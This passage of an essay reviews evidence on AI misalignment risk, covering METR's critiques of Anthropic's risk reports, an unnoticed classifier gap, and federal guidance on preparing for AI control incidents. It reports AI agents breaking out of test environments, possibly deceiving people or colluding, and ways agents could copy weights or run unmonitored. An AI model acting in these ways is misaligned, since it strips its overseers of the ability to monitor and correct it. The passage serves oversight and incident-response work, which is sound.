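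In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

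This is close to what we would expect if the objection were right. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much harm, a more capable model won't have that protection. The reviewers didn't find that Anthropic could catch or stop a considerably more capable model, which is the finding that would support the reply. But the review was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so it is better evidence that the company hadn't proved its case than that its defences would fail. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

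An outside security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low". It also describes a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers against chemical and biological misuse. A defence can evidently stop working for most of a year without an obvious sign. Regular staged attempts would probably have exposed the gap much sooner.

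Warnings about the pace of AI research have similar problems. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the tests to show further improvement. In May, METR (2026) had found that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

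METR had much more access for the November work, but readers can't check most of what it saw. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers, which is sensible because faster rivals could make the race more dangerous. But the public has to rely on METR's judgement about evidence that even METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret.

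### Better detection and better investigations

AI developers responded to the break-outs of summer 2026 by quickly tightening their test environments. Verma argues that this isn't enough, because nobody can contain or control what they can't see. The evidence mostly supports this, but several of the worst delays in detection happened because nobody was looking. If OpenAI had been running its monitors, they would have caught the July agents. Staged break-out attempts in poorly monitored systems would show whether defenders need better monitors or only need to run the ones they have.

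American agencies now recommend some of this work. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), NIST (the government's standards institute), the NSA (its electronic intelligence agency) and CISA (its cybersecurity agency) set out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. "Super intelligence" is their term for advanced AI systems. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments in which developers test AI.

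The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight or the operator's limits on the task. Actions that an outside attacker tricked the agent into taking don't count. A "near-miss" stops short of an incident but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Near-misses should be more common than incidents, so counting them could reveal a trend sooner, though the count would still miss well-hidden ones.

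Among other things, the agencies advise developers to:

- Assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses, and test the controls with both people and AI before relying on them.
- Watch for ways an agent could copy its weights or run a model without monitoring.
- Check that the monitors themselves work, and run drills for detecting, stopping and reporting an incident.
- Verify containment before restarting agents, and bring in independent auditors.

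The guidance would make staged tests more common, but it doesn't require anyone to run them or publish the results. The agencies leave severity scores for future work, so two companies could still count the same event differently. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also lists monitoring, collecting evidence and sharing incident information as work still to do.

Developers also need to decide in advance what they will do if a measurement gets worse. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) argued for emergency protocols a year before the Hugging Face attack. The agencies recommend a written policy with automatic enforcement. Such a policy could, for example, stop a training run if detection fell below 80% in two successive rounds of staged attempts. Without such a rule, managers under pressure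 to release a model could easily dismiss a bad result as chance.

When a real incident comes to light, METR wants independent researchers to lead the investigation or at least review it in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators would establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training and judge whether the developer's planned fix would address it.

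Such an investigation could take weeks or months, compared with the six days that outside investigators spent at OpenAI. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data and checking how the resulting model behaves. These experiments could help explain why a count of incidents is falling. Agents should behave better even where they have no reason to expect monitoring if a developer's fix removed the cause, but they should misbehave in new places if it only taught them to avoid the monitors.
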